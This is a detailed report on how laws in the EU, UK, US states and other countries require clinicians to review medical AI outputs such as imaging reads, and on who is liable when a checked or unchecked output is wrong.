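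Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to three, with six abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove AI requirements that duplicate the device rules and have the Commission propose tailored requirements. It also wants health institutions to have rules on the documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the Council, which had recently insisted on keeping devices under the AI Act.

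Doctors and manufacturers disagree about the change. MedTech Europe sees the revision as the main chance to settle what the Omnibus left unresolved. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants to keep the current regime because the Act already contains simplifications for devices and the Commission has published guidance on how the two sets of rules fit together. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects that safeguards would depend on later measures with no guaranteed timing or scope. TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection bodies, also warns of new risks to patients, though its members have a commercial interest in independent testing.

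The argument about duplication is stronger for manufacturers than for hospitals. The MDR already requires manufacturers to manage risks, document their products and monitor them, so some of their work under the AI Act would be repetition. But the MDR has no equivalent of the hospital's duty under Article 26 of the AI Act to assign competent, supported people to oversee the AI. If legislators remove Article 26 for medical devices, that duty will disappear unless they write a replacement.

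### Italy, France and Germany

National rules can go further, because Article 26 leaves a hospital's other duties under national law intact. Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, contains the clearest statement that a doctor must decide. Its Article 7 describes AI in healthcare as a support for prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, and always leaves the decision to members of the medical profession. Patients also have a right to know when AI is being used.

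Read literally, Article 7 would make it difficult to release mammograms that AI classed as normal without a doctor reading them, because no doctor would have decided anything about the individual woman. Its wording treats AI as a support for diagnosis, which fits poorly with the argument a hospital might make that doctors decided when they chose the software and its threshold. But the law does not require a specialist or specify how closely the doctor must examine the case. A family doctor who accepted an AI diagnosis after a glance might comply, though she could still be negligent.

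French law regulates what people are told about medical AI more than how decisions are made with it. Article L. 4001-3 of the Public Health Code, added in 2021, covers medical devices that use algorithms trained on very large datasets. A health professional who uses such a device must make sure that the patient has been told about it and, where relevant, about the resulting interpretation. The professionals involved must have access to the patient data the algorithm used and its results, and developers must make sure that users can understand how the algorithm works. These provisions make a review possible but do not require one for each output.

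French debate about the law centred on a broader idea, the "human guarantee", which France's national ethics committee supported in 2018, though the article does not use the phrase. In one version, a panel that includes doctors and patients' representatives regularly re-examines a sample of the AI's cases. This could reveal a frequent error that individual doctors had come to accept, but it would be much less useful for finding rare misses. If software misses something significant in one of every 400 films it clears, a panel that reviewed 100 of the cleared films would have only about a 22% chance of seeing a miss.

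Section 630a of the German Civil Code requires treatment to meet the generally accepted professional standards of the time, unless the patient and provider agree otherwise. Courts interpret this as the standard of an experienced specialist in the field, the *Facharztstandard*. A trainee may treat a patient if supervision keeps the care at that level, because the standard concerns mainly the quality of care rather than the clinician's title.

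In principle, a German hospital could therefore argue that an AI result that no specialist had read was as good as a specialist's. This would be hard to argue successfully today because of the significant misses in the British chest X-ray studies. That could change as evidence accumulates and professional guidelines adopt AI, and a specialist who refused to use AI might eventually fall below the standard of care.

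### The UK's radiation rules

The AI Act does not apply to UK hospitals, but a UK rule comes closer than the Act to requiring a human check of every result. Under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, a hospital must ensure that somebody makes and records a clinical evaluation of each patient's exposure to radiation. Nash and colleagues interpret this rule as preventing autonomous chest X-ray reports.

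The regulations do not mention AI. Nash and colleagues base their interpretation on the hospital giving the task of evaluation to an "operator", who must be a person with adequate training. The operator does not have to be a radiologist. A reporting radiographer can evaluate a chest X-ray, and an orthopaedic surgeon can evaluate the images she takes while fixing a fracture, if the hospital's procedures entitle them to.

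The rule applies to X-rays, mammograms, CT scans and nuclear medicine, which expose patients to ionising radiation, but not to MRI, ultrasound, ECGs or photographs. This helps explain why DERM can discharge a patient with suspected skin cancer without a clinician seeing the images, while somebody has to evaluate an X-ray of a sprained ankle. The regulations were designed to ensure that every dose of radiation has a medical benefit, not to sort AI outputs by risk.

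EU countries have related rules, because the UK regulations implemented a 2013 EU directive on radiation protection. Under that directive, a practitioner is responsible for each medical exposure, including the clinical evaluation of its outcome. National law determines how a practitioner may fulfil this responsibility, so a CE mark for autonomous reporting does not settle whether a hospital in a particular country may use the function.

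### Whether oversight duties expect too much of the reviewer

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but neither warnings nor training reliably protected people in the experiments that gave them wrong advice. A manufacturer might try to meet this requirement with a warning in the manual, but that would change little in practice.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for making the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, because this does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital decides how many cases a radiologist reads in an hour and may decide whether she sees the AI result before forming her own opinion. The provider's duty is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can check that a warning exists, but it is much harder to establish whether a tired radiologist was aware of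 her tendency to agree with the software.

One reply is that Article 14 requires not only awareness but also that people can oversee the system "effectively". On that reading, a manufacturer would need evidence that the intended users catch errors, for example from a test that includes deliberately wrong outputs. The wording supports this reading, but the article sets no minimum correction rate and gives no method for measuring one. Technical standards could supply both, and the people writing them still have time to do so before August 2028.

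Defenders of the Act can also point out that it does not rely on the reviewer alone. Providers of high-risk systems have separate duties on data quality, accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 presents oversight as especially important for the risks that remain. This defence is good when a hospital adds AI to its existing checks, but weaker when the hospital uses AI to justify removing a second reader, because the remaining reviewer then has to catch errors that a colleague might have caught.

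Some forms of oversight work without anyone spotting errors in individual cases. A hospital that monitors results can notice that the software is missing more cancers than expected and switch it off, even if radiologists accepted each wrong output. That protects later patients, but the hospital still has to find and recall the patients whose cancers the software has already missed.

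## Rules in the United States and other countries

US law does not generally require a specialist to confirm the output of medical AI. The FDA regulates the product and the states license the people who use it, so a hospital may have to check several sets of rules to find out whether a clinician must read an image that software has already read. A clinician must still read mammograms, but does not have to read the images from one kind of diabetic eye test.

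### Software that the FDA does not regulate

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without FDA review. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which products qualify. It replaced a 2022 version, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets four conditions, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces with the FDA's examples:

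- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

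Because of the first condition, the FDA still regulates nearly all the imaging software described in earlier sections, as well as software that interprets ECGs or analyses digital tissue slides. A program that drafts a summary and suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, for the radiologist to revise, can be exempt, but one that produces the same text by finding the abnormalities in the image itself is a device. Software that builds a 3D model from scans to plan orthopaedic surgery is also a device. An overlay on live surgical video presumably is too, because it analyses images.

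The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used, and what information was missing for the patient in question. In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads a patient's records, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it does not meet the condition because the doctor cannot tell which information it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or what most influenced the recommendation.

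Software for urgent decisions is not exempt either, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency cites automation bias, which it argues urgency makes worse. A program that estimates the risk of death in the 90 days after a lung transplant can be exempt, but one that predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements cannot. A sepsis alarm is a device even if it uses only information from the patient's record.

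Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined when a decision is time-critical. One of the FDA's examples makes the boundary harder to find. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can be exempt, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. A doctor could review the basis for a 24-hour prediction in a few minutes, so the agency seems to consider how soon harm could occur as well as how long a review takes.

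The fourth condition concerns the software's design and imposes no duty on the doctor. The software is still exempt if a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading the explanation. Because the FDA has not reviewed exempt software, the doctor's check may be the only one a recommendation gets. This is a concern for language models that suggest diagnoses from written records, because doctors in the trials with planted errors did worse when the advice was flawed. Software that fails the condition has to go through the FDA, but a clinician does not necessarily have to confirm each output. The guidance interprets a binding statute but is not itself binding.

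### How the cleared use determines the check

A manufacturer that wants to sell a device asks the FDA to authorise it for a particular use. The FDA's regulation on radiology triage software covers products that alert clinicians to urgent images while leaving every image in the reading queue. Its regulation on detection software covers products that draw a clinician's attention to part of an image but do not replace a radiologist's review. The FDA authorised the diabetic eye test IDx-DR to give a result without a physician confirming it. All three are devices, but the human review differs because the manufacturers proposed different uses and supplied different evidence.

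These limits are stricter for manufacturers than for doctors. A company that advertised triage software as a way to leave normal X-rays unread would be promoting a use the FDA had not authorised. But federal law generally lets doctors use a lawfully sold device for another purpose, which is called off-label use. In its practice parameter, the American College of Radiology advises against using triage software for diagnosis unless the practice has made an informed decision to use it off-label.

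A radiology group that let such software sign off on chest X-rays without a radiologist would therefore not automatically break FDA law. But the testing behind the FDA clearance would not support this use, because the manufacturer tested the software with radiologists still reading every image. The group would also have to satisfy state licensing rules and might have to defend its decision in court if a patient were harmed.

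### Mammograms and diabetic eye tests

Mammography has a much stricter rule. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, and each report must name that physician. FDA regulations under the Act specify the training these physicians need and require them to have read at least 960 examinations in the previous 24 months to remain qualified.

The US Mammography Quality Standards Act requires a physician to interpret every mammogram, so a US clinic could not copy the AITIC trial's strategy of leaving low-risk mammograms unread by radiologists. This requirement would still apply if the FDA cleared a product for autonomous reading. The Act does not require a second reader, so American programmes already use one radiologist for most women.

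Congress could change the Act, but some radiologists would then read too few mammograms to stay qualified. A radiologist who reads 1,000 mammograms a year is well above the required minimum, which averages 480 a year. If software cleared 64% of them, as in AITIC, she would read about 360 and lose her qualification. Smaller clinics might have to send the remaining images to a busier centre. Alternatively, the FDA might have to lower the minimum, even though the remaining images would be harder to read.

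US payment rules explicitly allow diabetic eye tests in which no person reads the images. Since 2021, the American Medical Association's billing code 92229 has covered retinal imaging with an autonomous analysis and report at the point of care. Separate codes cover photographs that staff or a physician review remotely. Medicare has had a national price for the autonomous test since 2022, which includes no payment for a physician's work.

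A primary care clinic can therefore earn money from the test without employing an eye specialist. For X-rays, however, Medicare pays the professional fee only if a physician interprets the image and writes a report. A hospital that released X-rays unread would save the radiologist's time but could not claim that fee.

### Texas

Texas has the most direct state rule on checking AI-generated material. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence and review all records created with it. The review must meet the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Practitioners must also tell patients that they used AI.

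The law plainly covers an AI-drafted X-ray report, but it is less clear whether it covers a triage score that moves an X-ray up the queue and never enters the patient's record. The law does not require the practitioner to be a specialist. A GP who uses an autonomous eye test can review the record to check that it belongs to the right patient and recommends the right follow-up, but she may not be able to tell whether the software read the photograph correctly. She could comply with the law without carrying out specialist validation in the sense used here.

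### Which California law covers imaging software

California has several laws on medical AI, many of which have little to do with reading images. Ninan (2024), in *AI in Medicine*, describes two from 2024. AB 3030 requires healthcare providers to disclose when generative AI wrote a message to a patient, and SB 1120 limits insurers' use of AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. A third law, AB 489, bars AI systems from posing as licensed professionals (Hooper, Lundy & Bookman, *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*).

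Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, the new law that bears on who checks an image, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), applies to AI that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to help with decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. Software that reorders a queue of X-rays affects the timing of care, and software that marks a nodule helps with diagnosis. The definition has no exception for images or for products the FDA has cleared. The law calls these products "clinical decision support systems", but they include devices that could never qualify for the FDA's exemption for clinical decision support.

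AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises this as a duty to ensure that the provider exercises that judgment, which is more than the text requires. A hospital could probably comply by giving radiologists the authority and time to reject AI outputs, even if one of them accepted an output after a glance.

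The bill's April version, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), was stricter. It barred clinical decisions based solely on AI output and required a professional to use independent judgment when reviewing and approving any decision that relied on it. According to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, doctors' groups opposed earlier versions because they thought the wording would broadly prohibit AI tools. The state's medical association became neutral after the bill's author, Mia Bonta, narrowed it.

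The final law keeps a ban on AI independently performing any clinical function legally reserved for licensed professionals. The August version already included this ban, according to an analysis by the Medical Board of California (2026). The ban clearly rules out AI-only mammogram reading, since federal law reserves that task for a physician. It probably also rules out releasing an AI diagnosis from a chest X-ray that nobody has read, because California treats diagnosis as part of the practice of medicine.

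Autonomous eye tests are harder to classify. The software gives patients a result without a doctor reading the photograph, which looks like an independent clinical function. A clinic could argue that the software only decides whom to refer and that an eye specialist makes the diagnosis, but this argument is weaker for patients with negative results, who never see the specialist. World Journal reports that neither Bonta's spokesperson nor the nurses' association that sponsored the bill gave an example of a current use that the law would prohibit, so regulators or courts may have to decide how to classify these tests.

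According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), California's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who violate the law, and licensing boards can seek a court order if a violation amounts to practising without a licence.

SB 503, signed on the same day, uses the same definition and therefore also covers imaging software, but its subject is bias. According to GovBuddy's *SB 503*, developers must document the risks of their systems and hospitals must monitor them. A hospital might discover this way that software misses more cancers in one group of patients, but the law does not require anyone to check each patient's result.

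Newsom vetoed two bills that would have gone further. Holland & Knight reports that SB 903 would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage in psychotherapy. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that opponents argued clinicians would have to sign off on even routine AI activity. Newsom considered the bill too broad but invited a narrower version.

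AB 2575 would have prohibited retaliation against workers for following or rejecting an AI recommendation. Newsom objected to its standard of proof and doubted that the state's labour commissioner had the medical expertise to judge such disputes. Without this protection, a radiologist who often overrules the software may worry that her employer will see her as slow. A hospital that punished her for overruling the software would arguably violate AB 1979, but she would have to rely on a regulator to act.

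### Pennsylvania and the federal government

The American College of Radiology reports that Pennsylvania's House passed a bill on AI in patient care and insurance reviews, with an emphasis on transparency and physician oversight. The bill cannot bind hospitals unless the state Senate also passes it and the governor approves it.

States are regulating AI while the federal government favours lighter regulation. National Law Review cites an executive order from December 2025 in which President Trump promised a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, and California enacted AB 1979 nine months after this one was issued.

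### The argument over AI-only reading in New York

At a forum on 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs the country's largest public hospital system, the 11-hospital NYC Health + Hospitals, proposed removing some of these checks. He said that hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI" if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. He wanted AI to read images such as mammograms and X-rays first, without a radiologist. This would save money if radiologists then read only the images that the software flagged as abnormal.

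Radiologists sharply criticized the suggestion. Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, which Katz once led, called it unrealistic and unhelpful at a meeting of the American Roentgen Ray Society, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. An article by Wilkins on the news site Futurism quotes a critic as saying that only someone with "zero understanding of radiology" would make such a naive claim.

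These replies do little to test the proposal. Katz's argument is stronger for mammograms than the critics acknowledge, because the software in AITIC cleared few cancers. However, two radiologists read the remaining images in that trial, while an American programme would normally use one. The argument is weaker for chest X-rays, where software cleared significant findings more often.

Autonomous reading faces greater legal obstacles for mammograms than for chest X-rays. For mammograms, Katz would need Congress to change the law as well as a product with FDA clearance for autonomous reading. The mammography law does not apply to chest X-rays, so the main obstacles there are FDA clearance, state licensing rules and the loss of the physician's fee. A hospital system seeking savings might therefore find it easier to start with chest X-rays, even though the evidence for them is less favourable.

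Both sides also have a financial interest in the outcome. Katz is responsible for a budget that includes radiologists' salaries, and radiologists would lose work if hospitals followed his advice. A trial in a US hospital system would be more informative than either side's claims.

### What radiologists' organisations recommend

In a joint letter to the FDA in 2020, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) argued against autonomous AI. They said an autonomous algorithm should be as safe as the physicians it replaces, which includes accounting for context and detecting findings other than the one it was designed for. AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* quotes them as calling this level of safety "a long way off" and writing that autonomous algorithms "should not be implemented at this time".

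The letter predates the results of MASAI and AITIC, so it is better evidence of what the profession thought in 2020 than of what the software can do now. Its point about other findings still applies to chest X-rays.

By January 2024 the two organisations had moved somewhat away from this position. Both joined the five-society statement by Brady and colleagues, which included methods for assessing whether a tool is suitable for autonomous use (Imaging Technology News, 2024).

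The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists, which joined that statement, also has ethical principles for AI. Under these principles, AI may improve a doctor's decisions, but the final decision about care follows a discussion between doctor and patient. This rule suits a choice between treatments better than a screening programme, in which most women receive a normal result by letter and never discuss it with a radiologist.

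The American College of Radiology approved its practice parameter for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting, effective 1 October. It recommends that a qualified reader incorporate AI outputs into the ordinary report, and that practices consider whether outputs go directly into a patient's record or wait for review. It also suggests monitoring how often readers override the software, which could identify people who need more training or a model that performs badly.

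These recommendations are not binding, and a radiologist does not break the law merely by disagreeing with the College. The College describes the document as educational, warns against using it as a legal standard of care, and accepts that a conscientious practitioner may depart from it. Courts may still consider its recommendations.

### China, Japan, South Korea and Brazil

China's 2017 rules on AI-assisted diagnosis allow AI only as an aid and reference, and require a qualified clinician to determine the final diagnosis. The government has since removed AI-assisted diagnosis from its national list of restricted medical technologies, so it is less clear how much force these rules still have. Rules on internet medicine issued in 2022 also forbid AI software to replace a doctor in an online consultation and ban automatically generated prescriptions.

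Japan reaches a similar result through a general rule, Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act, which reserves medical practice for doctors. In a December 2018 notice, the health ministry explained that a doctor who uses AI still makes the diagnosis or treatment decision and bears final responsibility for it. Under these rules, a hospital would struggle to justify sending out an AI diagnosis that no doctor had considered. But the notice does not require the doctor to be a specialist or set a minimum for how closely the doctor must examine the case.

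South Korea puts more of the duty on companies. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, treats AI in medical devices as a possible "high-impact" use. Businesses that provide high-impact AI must arrange human management and supervision, among other safeguards. This resembles the EU's approach in that a company can arrange supervision without having a doctor approve every result. The Medical Service Act reserves medical acts for licensed professionals, so a Korean hospital has to consider both laws.

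In Brazil, the Federal Council of Medicine regulates doctors' conduct. Its Resolution 2.454 of 2026 treats AI as a support tool and leaves the final decision with the doctor. It also forbids doctors to let AI communicate a diagnosis without human mediation. This would make it difficult to send patients automated results, even accurate ones.

China, Japan and Brazil all name a doctor as the person who decides, so patients know whom to hold responsible. These rules do much less to ensure that the doctor finds the AI's errors, because a doctor misled by an output can make the final decision in good faith.

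### The World Health Organization and the World Medical Association

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended in its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI that humans remain in control of medical decisions. However, its tuberculosis guidelines from the same year allow computer-aided detection software to replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis, in populations where screening is recommended. This recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence.

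These positions conflict less than they appear to. The software looks only for signs of tuberculosis, and people with a suspicious X-ray have a laboratory test before anyone confirms the diagnosis. Many of the places with the most tuberculosis have very few radiologists, so without the software, X-rays there may go unread. As with autonomous eye tests, this argument is weaker where trained readers are available.

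The World Medical Association, which represents national doctors' associations, takes a stricter position. Its 2025 statement on AI in medical care calls for a physician to remain in the loop and keep responsibility for clinical decisions. Like the WHO's guidance, the statement has no legal force unless a country or professional regulator adopts it.

| Country or body | Who must review | Which outputs | Does the rule bind? |
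|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mammography law | A physician qualified to interpret mammograms | All mammograms, with or without AI | Yes |
| United States, FDA device rules | Depends on the authorised use; nobody for some eye tests | Outputs of regulated devices | Yes for manufacturers; doctors may use devices off-label |
| Texas | The practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis | Records created with AI | Yes |
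| California, AB 1979 | A licensed provider must be able to exercise judgment; no duty to review each output | AI that helps decide timing of care, diagnosis or treatment | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| American College of Radiology | A reader who could interpret the image without AI | Imaging AI outputs | No |
| China | A qualified clinician | AI-assisted diagnoses; online consultations and prescriptions | Yes for internet medicine; less clear for the 2017 diagnosis rules |
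| Japan | A doctor, who makes the final decision | Diagnosis and treatment decisions made with AI | Yes, through the law on medical practice |
| South Korea | People assigned to supervise the system; no duty to review each output | High-impact AI, which can include medical devices | Yes |
| Brazil | The treating doctor | AI used in medical decisions; diagnoses given to patients | Yes for doctors |
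| WHO | Humans stay in control; software may replace the reader in tuberculosis screening | Medical AI in general; chest X-rays for tuberculosis | No |
| World Medical Association | A physician | AI used in clinical decisions | No |

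## Who is liable when a checked output was wrong

A patient harmed by a decision based on a wrong output may be able to sue the clinician, the hospital or the software's maker, depending on what went wrong. Laws that name a doctor as the person who decides do not settle who pays.

The claim against a clinician is normally for negligence. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both the United States and Germany, the patient has to prove that the clinician had a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The standard is what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances. US juries usually decide this after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on a court-appointed expert.

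A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for instance by buying unsuitable software or giving readers too little time. The claim against a maker is that its product was defective. Such claims can be difficult in the US because courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and a maker accused of giving poor warnings can often defend itself by arguing that it warned the doctor.

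Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to medical AI. Experts cited in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) see few established precedents in fields like radiology. Tacconelli and colleagues used invented cases because there were not enough real ones. Neither source cites a judgment about a clinician who had checked an AI output, and the claims in the TruDi lawsuits are still allegations.

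### The clinician follows wrong advice

If software labels a chest X-ray normal and the radiologist agrees, but both have missed a tumour, she cannot defend herself simply by blaming the software, because she had the image too. A court would ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour. According to Eskenazi, Ernewein and Lecrenais (2025) in *Healthcare AI 2025*, French law treats AI as a support tool and leaves clinicians fully responsible for their decisions.

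If a radiologist and the software both miss a tumour, the software's agreement may help her defence, because it suggests that the tumour was hard to see. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable when she had agreed with the AI than when she had disagreed.

The patient would find it harder to win against the maker, because one miss does not prove a defect. If the maker has disclosed the rate at which its product misses nodules, a patient whose nodule was missed must also show, for example, that the actual rate is higher or that an update introduced a fault. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that the cause of an error is hard to establish when nobody can tell why the software produced its output.

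### The clinician rejects right advice

Dismissing a correct AI alert probably worsens a radiologist's legal position, because the patient's lawyer can use the overruled mark to point out the abnormality to the jury. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone has pointed out an abnormality to jurors, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

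Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how an AI's findings affect people's judgments of a radiologist's liability. Their experiment, with more than 1,300 participants, was published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025 and is described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bettelheim reports the results for two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed a bleed on a brain scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff. Participants sided with the plaintiff less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, but Bettelheim does not give those percentages, so the effect of the AI's disagreement cannot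 be calculated from these figures.

Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. This was sensible, because most of the nodule alerts that experts reviewed in LungIMPACT were false, so a radiologist who dismissed one was usually right. A jury that sees only the alert she wrongly dismissed cannot know this. A hospital that has measured its software's error rate on its own patients could give the jury that figure.

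The same team later found that double-checking AI results could make jurors less likely to blame the radiologist, though Bettelheim questions whether radiologists have the time.

These percentages measure individual opinions and don't predict how often patients would win in court, where jurors have to reach a verdict together. Both cases also involved catastrophic harm, which may have made people more willing to blame someone. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, but lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes can still affect what a hospital pays.

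If a radiologist wrongly dismisses a correct AI output, the hospital may have to pay as the radiologist's employer, but the maker has a strong defence because its product was right. A patient might argue that the radiologist had come to ignore the software because of its constant false alarms, but would then have to show that the alarm rate made the product defective.

### The clinician follows right advice

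When the output is correct and the clinician accepts it, the patient normally has no claim over the diagnosis, even if treatment goes badly. For example, if software correctly identifies a small breast cancer and the operation to remove it causes a lasting injury, the patient could sue over how the surgeon operated or over a failure to explain the alternatives, but detecting the cancer was not negligent.

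Legal scholars feared that doctors would reject AI advice that departed from standard care, even when it was right for the patient, because courts favour customary treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern with 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor received an AI recommendation for either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the woman in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

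Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants, including physicians from four university hospitals. The table shows the average ratings, grouped by the dose the patient received.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI in favour | Standard dose, AI against | Unusual dose, AI in favour | Unusual dose, AI against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
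| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

For either dose, US participants in 2020 rated the doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended that dose. In 2023 the difference was 0.42 points, about two-thirds smaller, although Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. Differences between the samples may explain some of the drop, since Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their US participants for reasons such as failing attention checks.

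Both papers conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from following AI advice. That is a fair reading of the ratings, but these experiments resemble a trial even less than Bernstein's. Participants gave a rating instead of a verdict, and they did not hear opposing experts argue about the dose. Nearly all the average ratings were above the midpoint of 4, so most of these doctors might not have been found negligent.

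### No one looked

If software releases a result that no clinician has examined, the patient's claim is against the people who chose to release results unchecked. A court would probably consider whether the hospital had tested the software on its own patients, set a suitable threshold and monitored what it missed. The GP who ordered the test could also be negligent if she let a normal result override worrying symptoms.

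The maker's legal position depends on what it sold the product to do. If a hospital used triage software to decide which X-rays to leave unread, the maker could reply that it had designed and tested the product for use with a reader. The maker of an autonomous eye test cannot argue that an eye specialist should have caught the error, because the product is meant to work without one.

US payment rules may make such cases more common. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes a proposal to let health facilities bill for AI analyses produced without a physician's involvement at the point of care. A hospital that billed this way could hardly argue in court that a physician had checked the result. However, state governments still expect licensed people to be accountable for AI-supported care, according to Legal 500's *The AI Doctor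 Will See You Now* (2026).

If a clinician never opened the image, her signature makes her legal position worse. She has signed for a review she did not do, and a lawyer can prove this from the viewing records more easily than proving that she reviewed the image carelessly.

### How fear of a lawsuit changes the check

If juries are harsher on doctors who overrule AI, a reviewer has a reason to agree with it even when she trusts her own reading more. The pressure is strongest when the software reports disease. A radiologist who dismisses the alert may have to defend that decision in court, but she would rarely have to defend ordering another scan. Two radiologists in the brain aneurysm experiment described this pressure when discussing marks they doubted. Bernstein worries that it will lead to more defensive medicine, meaning tests that protect the doctor more than the patient.

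If alerts are false as often as those were, most of the extra scans will be unnecessary. Much of the value of a radiologist's check comes from dismissing false alarms, and fear of liability makes radiologists less willing to dismiss them.

Radiologists are under less legal pressure to agree with the software when it marks nothing. If a radiologist suspects a tumour that the software has not marked, she can order a scan at little legal risk. But if she is tired or unsure, she may dismiss her suspicion more easily because she knows the software's negative result would help her in court.

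### Blame for a reviewer who could not catch the error

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe a clinic that introduces accurate software, reduces its physicians to checking the results and gives them more patients because checking is quicker. Most of the physicians would come to accept whatever the software suggests. If one of them approves a harmful error, the clinic can blame the physician who signed, although it designed the workflow that made a proper check impossible. Giorgetti and colleagues use Elish and Hwang's term "liability sponge" for such a person, who takes blame that belongs partly to the hospital or the software's maker.

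The public may accept this arrangement. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who reported that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants to shift the burden of liability. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) reports that the AMA's October 2026 framework assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that determine who covers the cost of a claim.

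In November the AMA went further. It will seek laws protecting physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, and it wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable for defective products, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such protection would relieve the pressure on physicians to agree with the tool. But unless it excluded carelessness, it could leave a patient with nobody to sue when a doctor ignored a correct alert, since the product was not defective.

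The main reply to Giorgetti and colleagues is that having a named clinician protects patients. She has a personal reason to check the output carefully and the authority to reject it. An injured patient also knows whom to approach, whereas a hospital and a software company might blame each other for years. Giorgetti and colleagues also want to keep human oversight, because it can catch errors and bring the patient's preferences into the decision.

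This reply is convincing only when the clinician can do the job. The threat of a lawsuit cannot help her find a tumour in a film she has ten seconds to read, and it gives the hospital no reason to allow her more time if she is the one who pays for the miss. She has some responsibility, since she can refuse to sign or report that the workload is unsafe. But the hospital sets the number of cases, so it should be liable when that number makes proper checking impossible. Many legal systems already let a patient recover full damages from any party responsible for the same injury and leave the defendants to divide the amount among themselves. The patient can then claim against a named doctor without that doctor having to bear the whole loss.

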